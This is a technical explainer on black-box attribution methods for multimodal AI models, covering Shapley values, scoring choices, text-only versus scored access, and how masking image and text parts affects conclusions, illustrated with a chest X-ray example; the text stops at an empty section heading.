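# Black-box attribution of multimodal model answers to image and text evidence

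## What black-box attribution asks of a multimodal model

Black-box attribution methods estimate which parts of the input an AI model's answer depended on. The investigator changes the input, runs the model again and compares the outputs, without looking inside the model. Researchers apply these methods to vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text, to find out which image regions, which words, or which of the two inputs mattered. The resulting attribution is either a score for each part of the input or a chosen set of parts.

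Suppose a hospital gives a multimodal model a chest X-ray and a short clinical note, and asks whether the heart is enlarged. The X-ray shows an enlarged heart, the note mentions one, and the model answers yes. That answer alone doesn't show whether the model relied on the X-ray. The model might answer from the X-ray and ignore the note, or copy the note and barely use the X-ray. Either input might be enough without the other. The model might also need both, for example if the heart looks borderline on the X-ray and the model says yes only because the note mentions enlargement. Or it might say yes even with a blank image and an empty note, because people who ask this question in its training data usually have a reason to suspect an enlarged heart. A doctor who wants a second opinion on the X-ray gets one in only some of these cases.

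"Rest on" can also mean either that the image is enough for the answer or that the answer would change without it. When the note repeats what the film shows, the image can be enough without being needed.

### How the answer comes out

A vision-language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the image, the prompt and the tokens it has already written. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product. For an image $I$, a prompt $q$ and an answer $y$ of $n$ tokens, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, write it as

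$$p(y \mid I, q) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid I, q, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95 has a probability of 0.684. Software usually reports natural logarithms instead ("logprobs"), because logarithms add where probabilities multiply: here −0.105, −0.223 and −0.051, for a total of about −0.380.

A token probability describes the model's next step. If "yes" has a probability of 0.95, a model that samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities would write "yes" about 95 times in 100. This probability doesn't measure the chance that this patient's heart is enlarged.

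The formula includes the earlier tokens as well as the image, and those tokens can hide the image's influence. For example, if the model writes "cardiomegaly", the medical word for an enlarged heart, in two pieces, "megaly" is close to certain after "cardio" whatever the image shows, so the image will seem to have had no influence on it. The problem grows when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the evidence was an officer's cap in a picture. A score that counted only direct influence on the answer ranked the cap 164th of 176 image patches. Counting the influence through intermediate words such as "wearing" and "badge" moved it to 2nd.

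### Two levels of access

How much of this an investigator can see depends on who runs the model. Text-only access lets the investigator send inputs and read the generated text, while scored access also gives the probabilities the model assigns to output tokens or answer options. If hiding the film lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85, an investigator with scored access can measure the drop with two queries. With text-only access, both answers will most likely be "yes", so the investigator has to repeat each query many times and count how often each answer appears.

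Researchers use "black-box" both for models that return token probabilities and for models that return only text, which can mislead anyone choosing a method. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, call their method, EAGLE, a black-box framework. EAGLE doesn't use the model's internals, but its search needs the probabilities of the tokens it explains. In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) assume a black-box interface for vision-language models that also returns an answer-token probability. Neither method runs as published on a service that returns only text.

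Several leading services now return only text, without log-probabilities (logprobs). *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced logprobs for Gemini models on Google's Vertex AI cloud service in July 2025. By April 2026, a user of the Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro previews was getting an error message that the model did not support them, according to the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug. The reply was that the service was working as intended and that 3.X models no longer return logprobs. A forum reply is weaker evidence than official documentation, but it fits the error message. In 2025, Anthropic listed the logprobs field as ignored for developers who call its Claude models through OpenAI's software kit.

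Only some OpenAI models seem to provide log-probabilities. The flagship, GPT-6 Astra, does not support them, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). For the rest of the family, according to OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the logprobs parameters unless reasoning effort, the setting for how much the model works through a problem before it answers, is "none". GPT-6.1 Sol lacks that setting. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have it and accept images, so they probably provide log-probabilities for answers about images, though the guide only implies this. An attribution made at "none" explains how the model answers without reasoning, so it would not explain the answers a hospital gets from the same model with reasoning switched on.

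Hosted models can also change during an investigation. Three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September 2026, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded both models' image understanding, and recommended that developers rerun evaluations involving images. Attributions made before the fix describe a version of the models that nobody can query any more.

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it with scored access, and much of the evidence for scored methods comes from small open-weight models. Chen and colleagues tested EAGLE on versions of LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5 with 3 to 7 billion parameters, and Gu and colleagues used vision-language models in the same size range. It is an open question whether the results hold for the much larger closed models.

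Attention methods add up the weight that the model's layers give each part of the input when producing a token. Gradient methods compute how sensitive the token's probability is to small changes in each input value. Both require the model's internal computations, which providers of closed models don't share.

With an open model, the investigator can also use gradients or attention. On image captions from LLaVA-1.5 7B, EAGLE took 258 seconds and 16 GB of GPU memory, while a gradient-based method took 15 seconds and 37 GB. Attention can also be a decent guide. *OmniTrace* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) summed the attention on each passage, image or second of audio and video. On the model used to tune this method, the units it picked had 77 to 96% of the effect of those found by hiding each unit in turn, which took 16 to 41 extra runs per question. On another model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, the units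 it picked in documents of text and images had only about a quarter of the effect of those it picked after being fitted to data from hiding inputs. In both cases, Yan and colleagues had to hide inputs to find out how good the attention scores were.

### Neighbouring tasks

Locating an object is a separate task from attribution. A detector can draw a perfect box around the heart on the film even when the model's answer came from the note. The two tasks are easily confused because researchers often score attributions by location. In the Pointing Game, one of the tests Chen and colleagues use, an attribution passes if its highest point falls inside the annotated outline or box of the object. If a model answered "surfboard" because of the surrounding waves, a correct attribution map would highlight the waves and fail this test.

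A citation gives the reader somewhere to check a claim, but a textbook can support a sentence that the model produced without using it. The literature on citation also uses the word "attribution" for this kind of support. *MULTATTNATTRIB* (2026), for instance, defines its task as a function that takes a question, a document and an answer, and returns the text span or images that support the answer. The model that wrote the answer is not an input, so the correct output would be the same if a person had written it. Asking the model for its own citations does not establish which evidence it used either, since, as Yan and colleagues point out, a citation is itself generated text.

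Tracing training data means varying the training set to find the examples that shaped the model, whereas black-box attribution keeps the trained model fixed and varies the input. If the model answers yes because thousands of reports in its training data paired that question with that answer, black-box attribution can show that the film was not needed for the answer, but it cannot identify the reports.

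### Scoring the answer with parts missing

To put numbers on the X-ray case, the investigator first divides the input into parts, units that stay or go as a whole. Here there are two, the film and the note, but parts can also be patches, objects, words or sentences. Something has to stand in for a removed part, such as black pixels for the film or blank text for the note. That stand-in is the reference input. The value function $v(S)$ is the output score when only the parts in the set $S$ keep their original content. For images, Gu and colleagues build the altered input as

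$$x_S = m(S) \odot x + (1 - m(S)) \odot x_0,$$

where $x$ is the original image, $x_0$ the reference image, $m(S)$ a mask with 1 at every kept pixel and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplication pixel by pixel. The model's probability for the target answer on $x_S$ then serves as $v(S)$. In the X-ray case the question stays in place throughout, since without it there is no answer to score. Suppose the four possible runs give these invented values:

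| Parts kept | $v(S)$, the probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| film and note | 0.95 |
| film only | 0.80 |
| note only | 0.85 |
| neither | 0.30 |

The leave-one-out effect of part $i$ is the fall in the score when the investigator removes only that part. It equals $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$, where $N$ is the set of all parts. The effect is 0.95 − 0.85 = 0.10 for the film and 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15 for the note. These effects sum to 0.25, but removing both parts lowers the score by 0.65. The sum is smaller because leave-one-out counts only what the other input cannot replace, and each input can replace most of the other.

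The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members, works from the other end. Start with every part removed and restore them one at a time. A part's Shapley value is its average added score over all the orders in which the parts could return:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

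Here $n$ is the number of parts, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in $S$ return before part $i$. The film adds 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 if it returns first and 0.95 − 0.85 = 0.10 if it returns second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.30. The note adds 0.55 if it returns first and 0.15 if it returns second, so its Shapley value is 0.35. Shapley values always sum to the full change, $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, which is 0.65 in this example.

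Yuan and colleagues use the two-part case with log-probabilities. Let $D_I$, $D_T$ and $D_{IT}$ be the falls in the log-probability of the response when they mask the image, the text or both. The image's value is then

$$\phi_I = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(D_I + D_{IT} - D_T).$$

This is the same average as before, because $D_I$ is what the image adds when we restore it second, and $D_{IT} - D_T$ is what it adds when we restore it first.

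With two parts, the exact formula needs only four runs. An image cut into 64 regions, the number Gu and colleagues use for image classification, has about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ possible sets of kept regions, so nobody computes the formula exactly at that scale. The formula also splits the interaction, the part of the change that goes beyond the separate effects, equally between the two parts. This even split is a convention, so the film's 0.30 out of 0.65 does not mean that the film accounted for 46% of the model's internal processing.

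In the last row of the table, with neither film nor note, the model still gives "yes" a probability of 0.30. This is the language prior, the probability that comes from the question's wording and the model's training alone. A leading question ("How enlarged is the heart?") could raise it considerably.

Chen and colleagues argue that comparing the answer's probability with and without the image is a poor measure of the language prior. The probability can rise and then fall as image regions are restored, so the comparison can miss much of the image's influence. They instead restore the regions in order of importance and add up how far the probability at each step lies above its lowest value. They take a small total as a sign that the token owes more to the language prior. However, they take the lowest value only over steps with at least one region restored. If the first region lifted the probability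 to its final level and it stayed there, the total would be zero even for a token that depended entirely on that region.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and the assumption underneath

An attribution is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model's output depends on, and plausible if it matches what a person would expect. A heat map that highlights the heart on a chest X-ray looks right to a radiologist, even if the model copied its answer from the clinical note. A map that highlights a metal marker in the corner looks absurd, but it may be faithful if only the cardiac ward uses that marker, since the model could have learned to associate it with heart disease.

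Gu and colleagues conclude that a test of faithfulness has to change the image and measure the model's response, and that a plausible heat map is not enough. Yan and colleagues use such changes as their main test and report agreement with human-marked evidence separately. They cite earlier work on video models, in which sensitivity to removed frames corresponded only weakly to the annotated evidence.

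Every method of this kind assumes that the model's response to an altered input is evidence of what its original answer depended on. But a black rectangle in place of a film may be so unlike the training images that the model's response to it is a poor guide to how it handles ordinary films. A harder problem would remain even with perfect replacements, because a small drop has two possible explanations. In the table, hiding the film lowers the value by only 0.10. The model may have hardly used the film, or it may have used the film when it was present and relied on the note when it was hidden. The four values fit both equally well, and more runs of the same kind would not separate them, because the explanations differ only in what happened inside the model during the original run. The values do support the narrower claim that, with the note in place, the answer would most likely still be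 yes without the film.

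## Choosing the part of the answer to explain and scoring changes in it

In the X-ray example, the whole answer was "yes". A model that is free to write more might say "Yes, the heart is mildly enlarged, with no fluid around the lungs". The investigator then has to decide whether to explain the "yes", the word "mildly", the clause about fluid or the entire sentence. The film and the note can matter differently to each. The investigator could also explain a contrast, such as why the model said "yes" rather than "no".

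The choice changes the result even when the model, the input and the method stay the same. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". When all earlier words could receive credit for "noir", most of it went to "Le chien est", which the model had just written. When only the words of the prompt could receive credit, most of it went to "black". Both results are correct, but only the second shows where the meaning of "noir" came from. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for concluding from a result like the first that the prompt did not matter. Across 120 questions put to a small language model, the model's own earlier words received 29% of the credit for the next word, and the question received 25%.

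For yes/no questions, the investigator can make it easier to choose which part of the answer to explain by controlling its format. In their test of hallucinated objects, Chen and colleagues told the models to answer strictly "Yes" or "No" first and explain afterwards, so the first token held the verdict. If a model wrongly said "Yes", they looked for the image regions that would have supported the correct answer, "No". "Yes" and "yes" are usually different tokens, so the investigator has to add their probabilities. A model that must give its verdict first may also reach it differently from one that can write out its reasoning beforehand.

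### Re-scoring the original answer

With scored access, the usual method is to hold the original answer fixed. The investigator gives the model the altered input together with the original answer and reads off the probability of each word in that answer. The model writes nothing new, so one pass is enough. To explain a single phrase, *CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) keeps everything the model wrote before the phrase and measures how much the phrase's log-probability falls when parts of the context are removed.

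MedFocus, a method for chest X-rays, hides one anatomical region at a time and uses a variant of this score. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, define the effect of hiding region $c$ as

$$\Delta_c = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max\bigl(0,\; \log p(y_t \mid x, q, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid \tilde{x}_c, q, y_{<t})\bigr),$$

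where $x$ is the original image, $\tilde{x}_c$ the image with the region blacked out, $q$ the question and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ the original answer. The $\max$ sets negative drops to zero, so a word that becomes more likely when the region disappears counts for nothing. Here is how that works for three words of an answer, with invented probabilities:

| Word | $p$ with the region | $p$ without it | Fall in log-probability | After clipping |
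|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| mildly | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| enlarged | 0.70 | 0.90 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Sum | | | 1.25 | 1.50 |

Clipping discards the last row, in which the region made "enlarged" less likely. Xiong and colleagues clip deliberately because they want evidence for the answer and regard such a region as contradicting it, but a doctor might well want to know about the contradiction. Scoring the whole answer also causes a problem, with or without clipping. Nearly all of the total in the table comes from "mildly", so a region that ranks first may explain the degree of enlargement and have little to do with the "yes".

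Clipping causes a second problem in long answers, because small random changes no longer cancel. Suppose hiding an irrelevant region moves the log-probability of each of 100 words by 0.02, half of them up and half down. The plain sum is zero, but the clipped sum is 1.0. Xiong and colleagues convert $\Delta_c$ into a ratio, $\exp(-\Delta_c)$. If no region brings the ratio below 0.75, they conclude that no single region drives the answer. A clipped sum of 1.0 gives a ratio of 0.37, so the irrelevant region alone would prevent that conclusion. They report far fewer answers without a driving region when models reason step by step, and suggest that reasoning makes models use the anatomy more consistently. Some of the difference may come from adding up more words.

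An average over the words doesn't grow with length in this way. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses the mean log-probability of the original answer. However, one decisive word has little effect on the average in a long answer.

### The odds of one option against the rest

When the answer is one of a few options, the investigator can score the odds of the chosen option. Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, use

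$$\ell_{\hat{y}}(\tilde{x}) = \log \frac{p(\hat{y} \mid \tilde{x})}{1 - p(\hat{y} \mid \tilde{x})},$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the option the model chose on the original input. It stays the same throughout, even if the model prefers another option on the altered input $\tilde{x}$. This score needs only the options' probabilities, and Hasić and colleagues also ran their method through an API on a multimodal language model with scored answer choices.

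The log-odds of an answer don't show which alternative gained probability. Suppose the options are "yes", "no" and "unclear", with probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, and hiding the film lowers "yes" to 0.50. The log-odds of "yes" fall by 2.94 whatever happens to the other two. If "unclear" rises to 0.45 and "no" to 0.05, the answer has mostly become less certain. If "no" rises to 0.45 and "unclear" to 0.05, the diagnosis is close to reversing. The contrast $\log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no})$ separates the two cases, falling by 1.15 in the first and 3.35 in the second, but it leaves out "unclear".

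The choice of score also affects which changes look large. Falls from 0.95 to 0.85 and from 0.55 to 0.45 are equal in probability, but the second is larger in log-probability (0.20 against 0.11) and the first is larger in log-odds (1.21 against 0.40). Log-odds magnify changes near certainty, so a fall from 0.999 to 0.99 in probability is a fall of 2.31 in log-odds. If the investigator scores one word and removes one part at a time, the ranking is the same on every scale, because all the falls start from the same value and a smaller final probability is always a larger fall. The choice matters when comparing different questions or using methods that average over many altered inputs. Using one such averaging method, Nguyen found that rankings by raw score, log-probability and probability agreed only loosely, with rank correlations of 0.47 to 0.62.

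Cohen-Wang and colleagues chose log-odds because they fit a linear model to the scores, and a linear model fit to probabilities can predict values below 0 or above 1. For a long answer, the choice between log-odds and log-probability hardly matters, because the probability $p$ of any exact paragraph is tiny, so $1 - p$ is almost 1 and the two scores are almost equal.

### When earlier words carry the evidence

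When the investigator holds the answer fixed, earlier words can hide the image's influence on a later one, as "cardio" did with "megaly". Chen and colleagues show a model's caption that reads "A cat is perched on a banana tree with green bananas and leaves". Suppose someone wants to know which part of the image led to "bananas". With the image hidden and the answer fixed, the model still receives the words "a banana tree with green", which make "bananas" an obvious next word. To use invented numbers, its probability might fall only from 0.92 to 0.88, while that of the earlier "banana" falls from 0.60 to 0.02. The score for "bananas" would then suggest that the image hardly mattered, even though the fruit in the image may be the reason the caption mentions bananas at all.

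Chen and colleagues report separate results for "sensitive tokens", whose score changes by more than 0.2 when they mask the entire image. This keeps words with little direct dependence on the image from diluting the results. But in this example, this threshold would also exclude "bananas", for the wrong reason.

The plain sum over the whole answer doesn't leak in this way. It equals the log-probability that the model would write that answer from scratch on the altered input, so it counts the image's effect on "bananas" when it scores the earlier word "banana". A simple remedy is to score the phrase from its first informative word onward, here "a banana tree with green bananas", instead of scoring only its last word. Yuan and colleagues keep the single word as the target and count the influence that reaches it through earlier words, as in the example of the officer's cap.

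Methods that read a model's internal states can have a different problem with earlier words. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) describes how the image map for one word can share patterns with the maps for preceding words and even punctuation. A map for "bananas" could then highlight a cat mentioned earlier in the answer.

When the model has already reasoned that "the heart takes up more than half the width of the chest", a final "yes" is nearly certain with or without the film. What the investigator usually wants is the probability of the answer $a$ over all the reasoning the model might write on the altered input:

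$$p(a \mid \tilde{x}, q) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid \tilde{x}, q)\, p(a \mid \tilde{x}, q, z).$$

Here $z$ stands for a possible reasoning text. Re-scoring the final answer with the original reasoning in place gives only one of the terms $p(a \mid \tilde{x}, q, z)$, and the model might never have written that reasoning without the film. Xiong and colleagues reduce this problem by scoring the reasoning along with the answer, but most of the words they score are then reasoning. They acknowledge that they don't generate the output again for each hidden region, and suggest doing so as an extension.

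### Writing the answer again

The alternative is to have the model answer the altered question from scratch. Nguyen treats this as separate from re-scoring the original answer, and the two can easily disagree. If hiding the note makes the model write "Cardiomegaly is present" instead of "The heart is enlarged", the original wording becomes much less likely although the diagnosis is the same. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.55, re-scoring shows a large drop, but a model that always picks its most likely word still outputs "yes".

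Xiong and colleagues prefer re-scoring because it isolates each region's effect on the answer the model gave, avoids sampling noise and takes one pass per region. These are good reasons to re-score a short answer without reasoning. When the response includes reasoning, regeneration is the better test of whether the final answer would stay the same. The investigator samples perhaps 20 complete responses on the altered input and counts the final answers, which estimates the sum above. Re-scoring with the old reasoning in place might give "yes" a probability of 0.98, while only 11 of 20 new responses end in "yes".

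The model service often determines how changes can be scored. Re-scoring a long answer requires a service that returns probabilities for words the user supplies. A service that returns them only for words it generates, or only for the few most likely candidates, may never return the probability of the original word. If the provider hides the reasoning text, users cannot hold it fixed.

### Comparing answers with text-only access

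With text-only access, the investigator has to regenerate the answer and measure how much the text changed. The simplest measure is exact match, which counts how often the new answer equals the old one. It suits yes/no and multiple-choice questions and is easy to interpret, but it takes many runs. The investigator needs about 140 runs of each version of the input to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in "yes" answers from 95% to 85% at the 5% significance level. Exact match is useless for free text, because almost any rewording counts as a change.

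PixelSHAP, which estimates how much each object in an image contributes to an answer, uses embedding similarity instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. Goldshmidt (2025), in *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On*, defines the value of leaving only the objects in $S$ visible as

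$$v(S) = \cos\bigl(E(y), E(y')\bigr),$$

where $y$ is the original answer, $y'$ the answer to the altered image and $E$ the embedding. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. For GPT-4o, Goldshmidt used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small.

A similarity score can compare any two answers, but it doesn't separate changes in content from changes in phrasing. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about grants that differed only in that one said funding "may be available" and the other "may very well be available". Their similarity was 0.96, and negating one of them gave a similarity of 0.98. Adding "very well" therefore lowered the similarity more than reversing the meaning did. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) explains that such scores mainly reflect the topic. The score can therefore be high for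 "the heart is enlarged" and "the heart is not enlarged", even though they are opposite diagnoses.

Goldshmidt's own results suggest that a fall in similarity is a weak sign of having found the right object. For each image, GPT-4o had written a question and named the object needed to answer it. PixelSHAP, applied to GPT-4o with its best masking method, ranked that object first in 61% of cases, while picking the largest object was right in 23%. Yet masking the largest object lowered the similarity almost as much as masking PixelSHAP's top-ranked object (23.7 against 27.6), because hiding any large object changes what a model has to write about.

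Some scores handle negation better. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) presents an embedding model and a scoring model trained on negated sentences. Monteiro Paes and colleagues include a score from an entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another. In their tests on summaries and questions about text, some scores that used only the output text gave explanations close to those from log-probabilities, though this depended on the model and the task. They had log-probabilities only for models with under a billion parameters, and none of the inputs were images.

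A third option is a judge model, a language model that takes the question and both answers and outputs whether they agree on the point at issue. It can ignore differences in phrasing and detect a "not", but it also makes mistakes and adds a query for every comparison. The investigator should present the two answers in random order and ask about one specific point ("do both say that the heart is enlarged?"). Before using the judge, the investigator should test it on pairs with known labels, including some that differ only by a "not".

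### How large a drop has to be

A model that samples its words will phrase the same answer differently each time, so its similarity to a reference answer falls even when the input is unchanged. Suppose the investigator keeps one answer about the X-ray as the reference, runs the unaltered query 20 more times, and finds similarities to the reference that average 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.03 and a minimum of 0.83. These numbers and those below are invented. The right starting point for measuring drops is 0.90, because measuring from 1, the reference's similarity to itself, would add about 0.10 of rephrasing to each region's effect.

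The investigator then masks a region and runs the query once. A similarity of 0.86 is not evidence of an effect, since it lies within the range of the unaltered runs. A similarity of 0.79 is lower than all 20. If masking had no effect, the new run would be equally likely to take any place among the 21, so it would come last about 5% of the time. A score that low is therefore reasonable evidence for one region chosen in advance, but if the investigator tested 64 irrelevant regions, about three would score that low by chance.

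More runs of the masked versions help. With 20 runs each, and about the same spread, the averages might be:

| Version of the film | Average similarity to the reference |
|---|---|
| unaltered | 0.90 |
| left lung masked | 0.88 |
| empty corner masked | 0.87 |
| heart masked | 0.74 |

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) describes a suitable test. The investigator pools the answers from the two versions, shuffles the labels "unaltered" and "masked" many times, and counts how often the shuffled groups differ by at least as much as the original groups. The standard error of a difference between two of these averages is about 0.0095, so the drop of 0.02 for the left lung is roughly two standard errors and would probably be significant.

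Crediting the left lung would still be a mistake, because masking an empty corner, which holds no evidence, lowered the similarity even more. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) reports that ordinary significance tests often detect a change after a rewording that should make no difference, and proposes testing against a set of harmless rewordings. For images, the harmless edits could be small masks over empty background. Only the drop of 0.16 from masking the heart clearly exceeds both the sampling noise and the effect of a harmless edit.

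Even then, someone has to read the answers, because the 20 responses with the heart masked might call the heart normal or say that a black rectangle covers it. The test can also miss a real change. If masking the heart had only changed "enlarged" to "not enlarged", the similarity might have stayed near 0.90, and more runs wouldn't necessarily have helped.

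## Dividing the image and text into parts and removing them

In the last example, the investigator chose in advance to mask the heart, the left lung and an empty corner. Only the chosen parts can receive scores, and each score depends on what replaces the masked part. Two investigators using the same film, model and scoring rule can therefore get different results if they choose different parts or replacements.

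### Parts of an image

Square patches are the simplest unit. They cover the whole image and need no second model, but their borders don't follow the image's content. *Interpreting Vision and Language Generative Models with Semantic Visual Priors* (Cafagna, Rojas-Barahona and colleagues, 2023) compared 12 patches with 11 irregular regions on a photo of a person with a glass. Asked what the person was doing, the model answered "drinking". The area around the glass received credit with both divisions, but a single irregular region captured the glass, while the grid split it across several patches.

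Smaller patches show more detail, but the number of model runs needed to test every combination grows quickly. With 11 parts there are $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ possible sets of kept parts, so 2,048 runs cover them all. A 4 × 4 grid has 65,536 sets, and 2,048 runs cover only 3% of them. For an 8 × 8 grid, 2,048 runs cover almost none of the sets, and Cafagna and colleagues warn that such a small sample can easily give unreliable explanations.

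Superpixels are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, so their borders tend to follow visible edges. (Some researchers, including Cafagna and colleagues, also use the word for square patches.) On a chest X-ray, the heart and the diaphragm below it have a similar brightness, so one superpixel could easily contain parts of both.

The irregular regions in the "drinking" example came from activity patterns in the model's image encoder, which an investigator cannot read in a closed model. Some regions matched the face, the glass or the shirt, while others only traced the edges and corners of the picture. Because the regions didn't cover the whole picture, Cafagna and colleagues made the remaining area a separate "leftover" part.

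PixelSHAP treats each whole object as one part. One model detects the objects and another traces their outlines, so the result is easy to read ("the cyclist mattered most"). But if the detector misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian is never hidden on its own and can't receive any credit. The other objects will then have low scores, or one of them will get the pedestrian's credit because its mask also covers the pedestrian. This is a limitation for anyone reading the scores, because nothing in them shows that an object is missing, although Goldshmidt describes the choice of detector as a matter of configuration and not a limitation. It would help to add a leftover part containing everything outside the listed objects, because if hiding that part changes the answer, the list is incomplete.

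MedFocus uses 11 named anatomical regions, such as the left lung and the outline of the heart, along with four left-right pairs. These names are convenient for doctors, but the regions are so large that a small nodule can only be attributed to the "left lung" or "right lung". In Xiong and colleagues' nodule example, the attributions for all the models they compared covered the lungs broadly. A single region may also miss part of the evidence for an enlarged heart, because radiologists often judge the heart's size by comparing its width with the width of the chest. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest adding finer regions or combinations wherever reliable masks exist.

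Even with the same list of names, the results depend heavily on how well the software draws the regions. Xiong and colleagues compared the region MedFocus selected with boxes drawn by experts, using intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover together. When they changed only the way MedFocus drew its regions, the average IoU ranged from 7% to 38%.

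### Parts of a text, and comparisons with the image

Removing a single word can change the meaning of the remaining text. If the investigator removes "no" from a note that reads "no fluid around the lungs", the note now reports fluid. Removing a whole sentence avoids this and usually leaves a note that a doctor could have written. Some systems also add retrieved passages to the prompt, which are excerpts that a search engine found for the question. Treating each passage as one part takes few runs and shows which document to check, but not which sentence in it mattered.

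An investigator can run the model fewer times by testing whole passages first and splitting only those whose removal changes the answer. But when two passages contain the same fact, as the film and the note did, the model can still use one if the other is removed. The investigator would then wrongly discard both. Removing all the apparently irrelevant passages together before ruling them out can catch this error.

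Ranking words and image patches in one list can be misleading when the image and text are divided into unequal numbers of parts. In the X-ray example, the film had a Shapley value of 0.30 and the note 0.35. Suppose the film has 60 patches and the note 7 words, with credit spread evenly within each. Every patch then gets 0.005 and every word 0.05, so all the words rank above all the patches even though the film and the note matter about equally. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model correctly counted two dogs, but two existing methods put no image patch among the ten most important tokens, many of which were option letters and punctuation. Those methods use the model's internals, and the number of patches may not be the only reason for their results, but black-box scores can have the same problem.

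Adding up the scores can instead bias the comparison toward the image. To find the image's share of the credit, *MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) adds up the absolute Shapley values of all patches and words, so errors in these values accumulate instead of cancelling. Suppose none of 256 patches and 7 words has any effect, but each estimate is off by 0.01 on average. The image totals 2.56 and the text 0.07, so the image appears to have 97% of the credit.

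Parcalabescu and Frank reduce this problem by keeping the numbers of image and text parts similar. They cut the image into more and smaller patches when the text is longer, which gave 16 patches in most of their experiments. A drawback is that the same object might fit into one patch with a short caption and spread over four with a long one.

### What replaces a removed part

Each replacement tests a slightly different question:

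| Replacement | Question it answers | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Black pixels | Does the answer depend on anything in this area? | A visible hole, whose shape and position can be informative |
| Blur | Does the answer depend on fine detail? | Brightness, position and rough outline, so a large heart still looks large |
| Mask or padding tokens | Does the answer depend on which words stood here? | The number and position of the missing words |
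| Deletion | What would the answer be if the note had never included this? | The surrounding words, which may now mean something else |
| Another image | Does the answer follow the image? | New evidence from the other image |
| Inpainting, which fills the gap with plausible background | What would the answer be if this object were absent from an ordinary picture? | Clues in the context, such as a surfer's crouch without the board |
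| Counterfactual edit | Would the answer change if this one fact were different? | Evidence for a different answer, plus any accidental changes |

Black pixels are not always a neutral replacement for a removed region. Air looks dark on an X-ray, so a black box over a lung could resemble a finding. The term "zero pixels" is also ambiguous. Zero is black in the original file, but most models rescale pixel values before using them, after which zero usually means the average colour of the training images, a medium grey.

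A blank film also differs from no film, because the model may report that a blank image is black but ask for the attachment if it is missing. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) treats an all-black or all-white image and a text-only question as separate conditions. A hospital that wants to know what happens when someone forgets to attach the film should send the question without one.

For text, Parcalabescu and Frank replace each removed word with a special mask token. This suits a model such as LXMERT, an older vision-language model trained to guess masked words. A model trained only to predict the next word may never have been trained on such a token. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) replaces the user's text with padding tokens and the image with a black one. It keeps the chat template, the markers that show where each message begins and ends, so the model still receives a well-formed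 request. The paper uses this setup for a gradient method, but keeping the template makes equal sense for black-box work. A service that accepts only ordinary text may not let users insert padding tokens, in which case the text can be deleted or replaced with a written placeholder such as "removed".

Swapping in another image removes the original evidence but also adds new evidence. If the investigator replaces the film with that of a healthy patient, the model may answer "no" because the new film shows a normal heart. Parcalabescu and Frank describe two earlier studies that reached opposite conclusions. The study that exchanged images and captions found that text mattered more, while the study that removed parts of the input found that the image mattered more. They suspect the studies disagreed because both measured changes in accuracy. The studies also had only one model in common, so the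 use of exchange instead of removal may explain only part of the disagreement, or none of it.

Neither removal nor swapping works well when the question is whether an image matches a caption. Suppose a model is given a photo of a dog and a caption about a cat, and correctly answers that they don't match. Without the photo, or with a random one in its place, the answer will most likely still be "no match". The photo then appears to have had no effect, even though the model needed it to detect the mismatch.

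### How models respond to altered images

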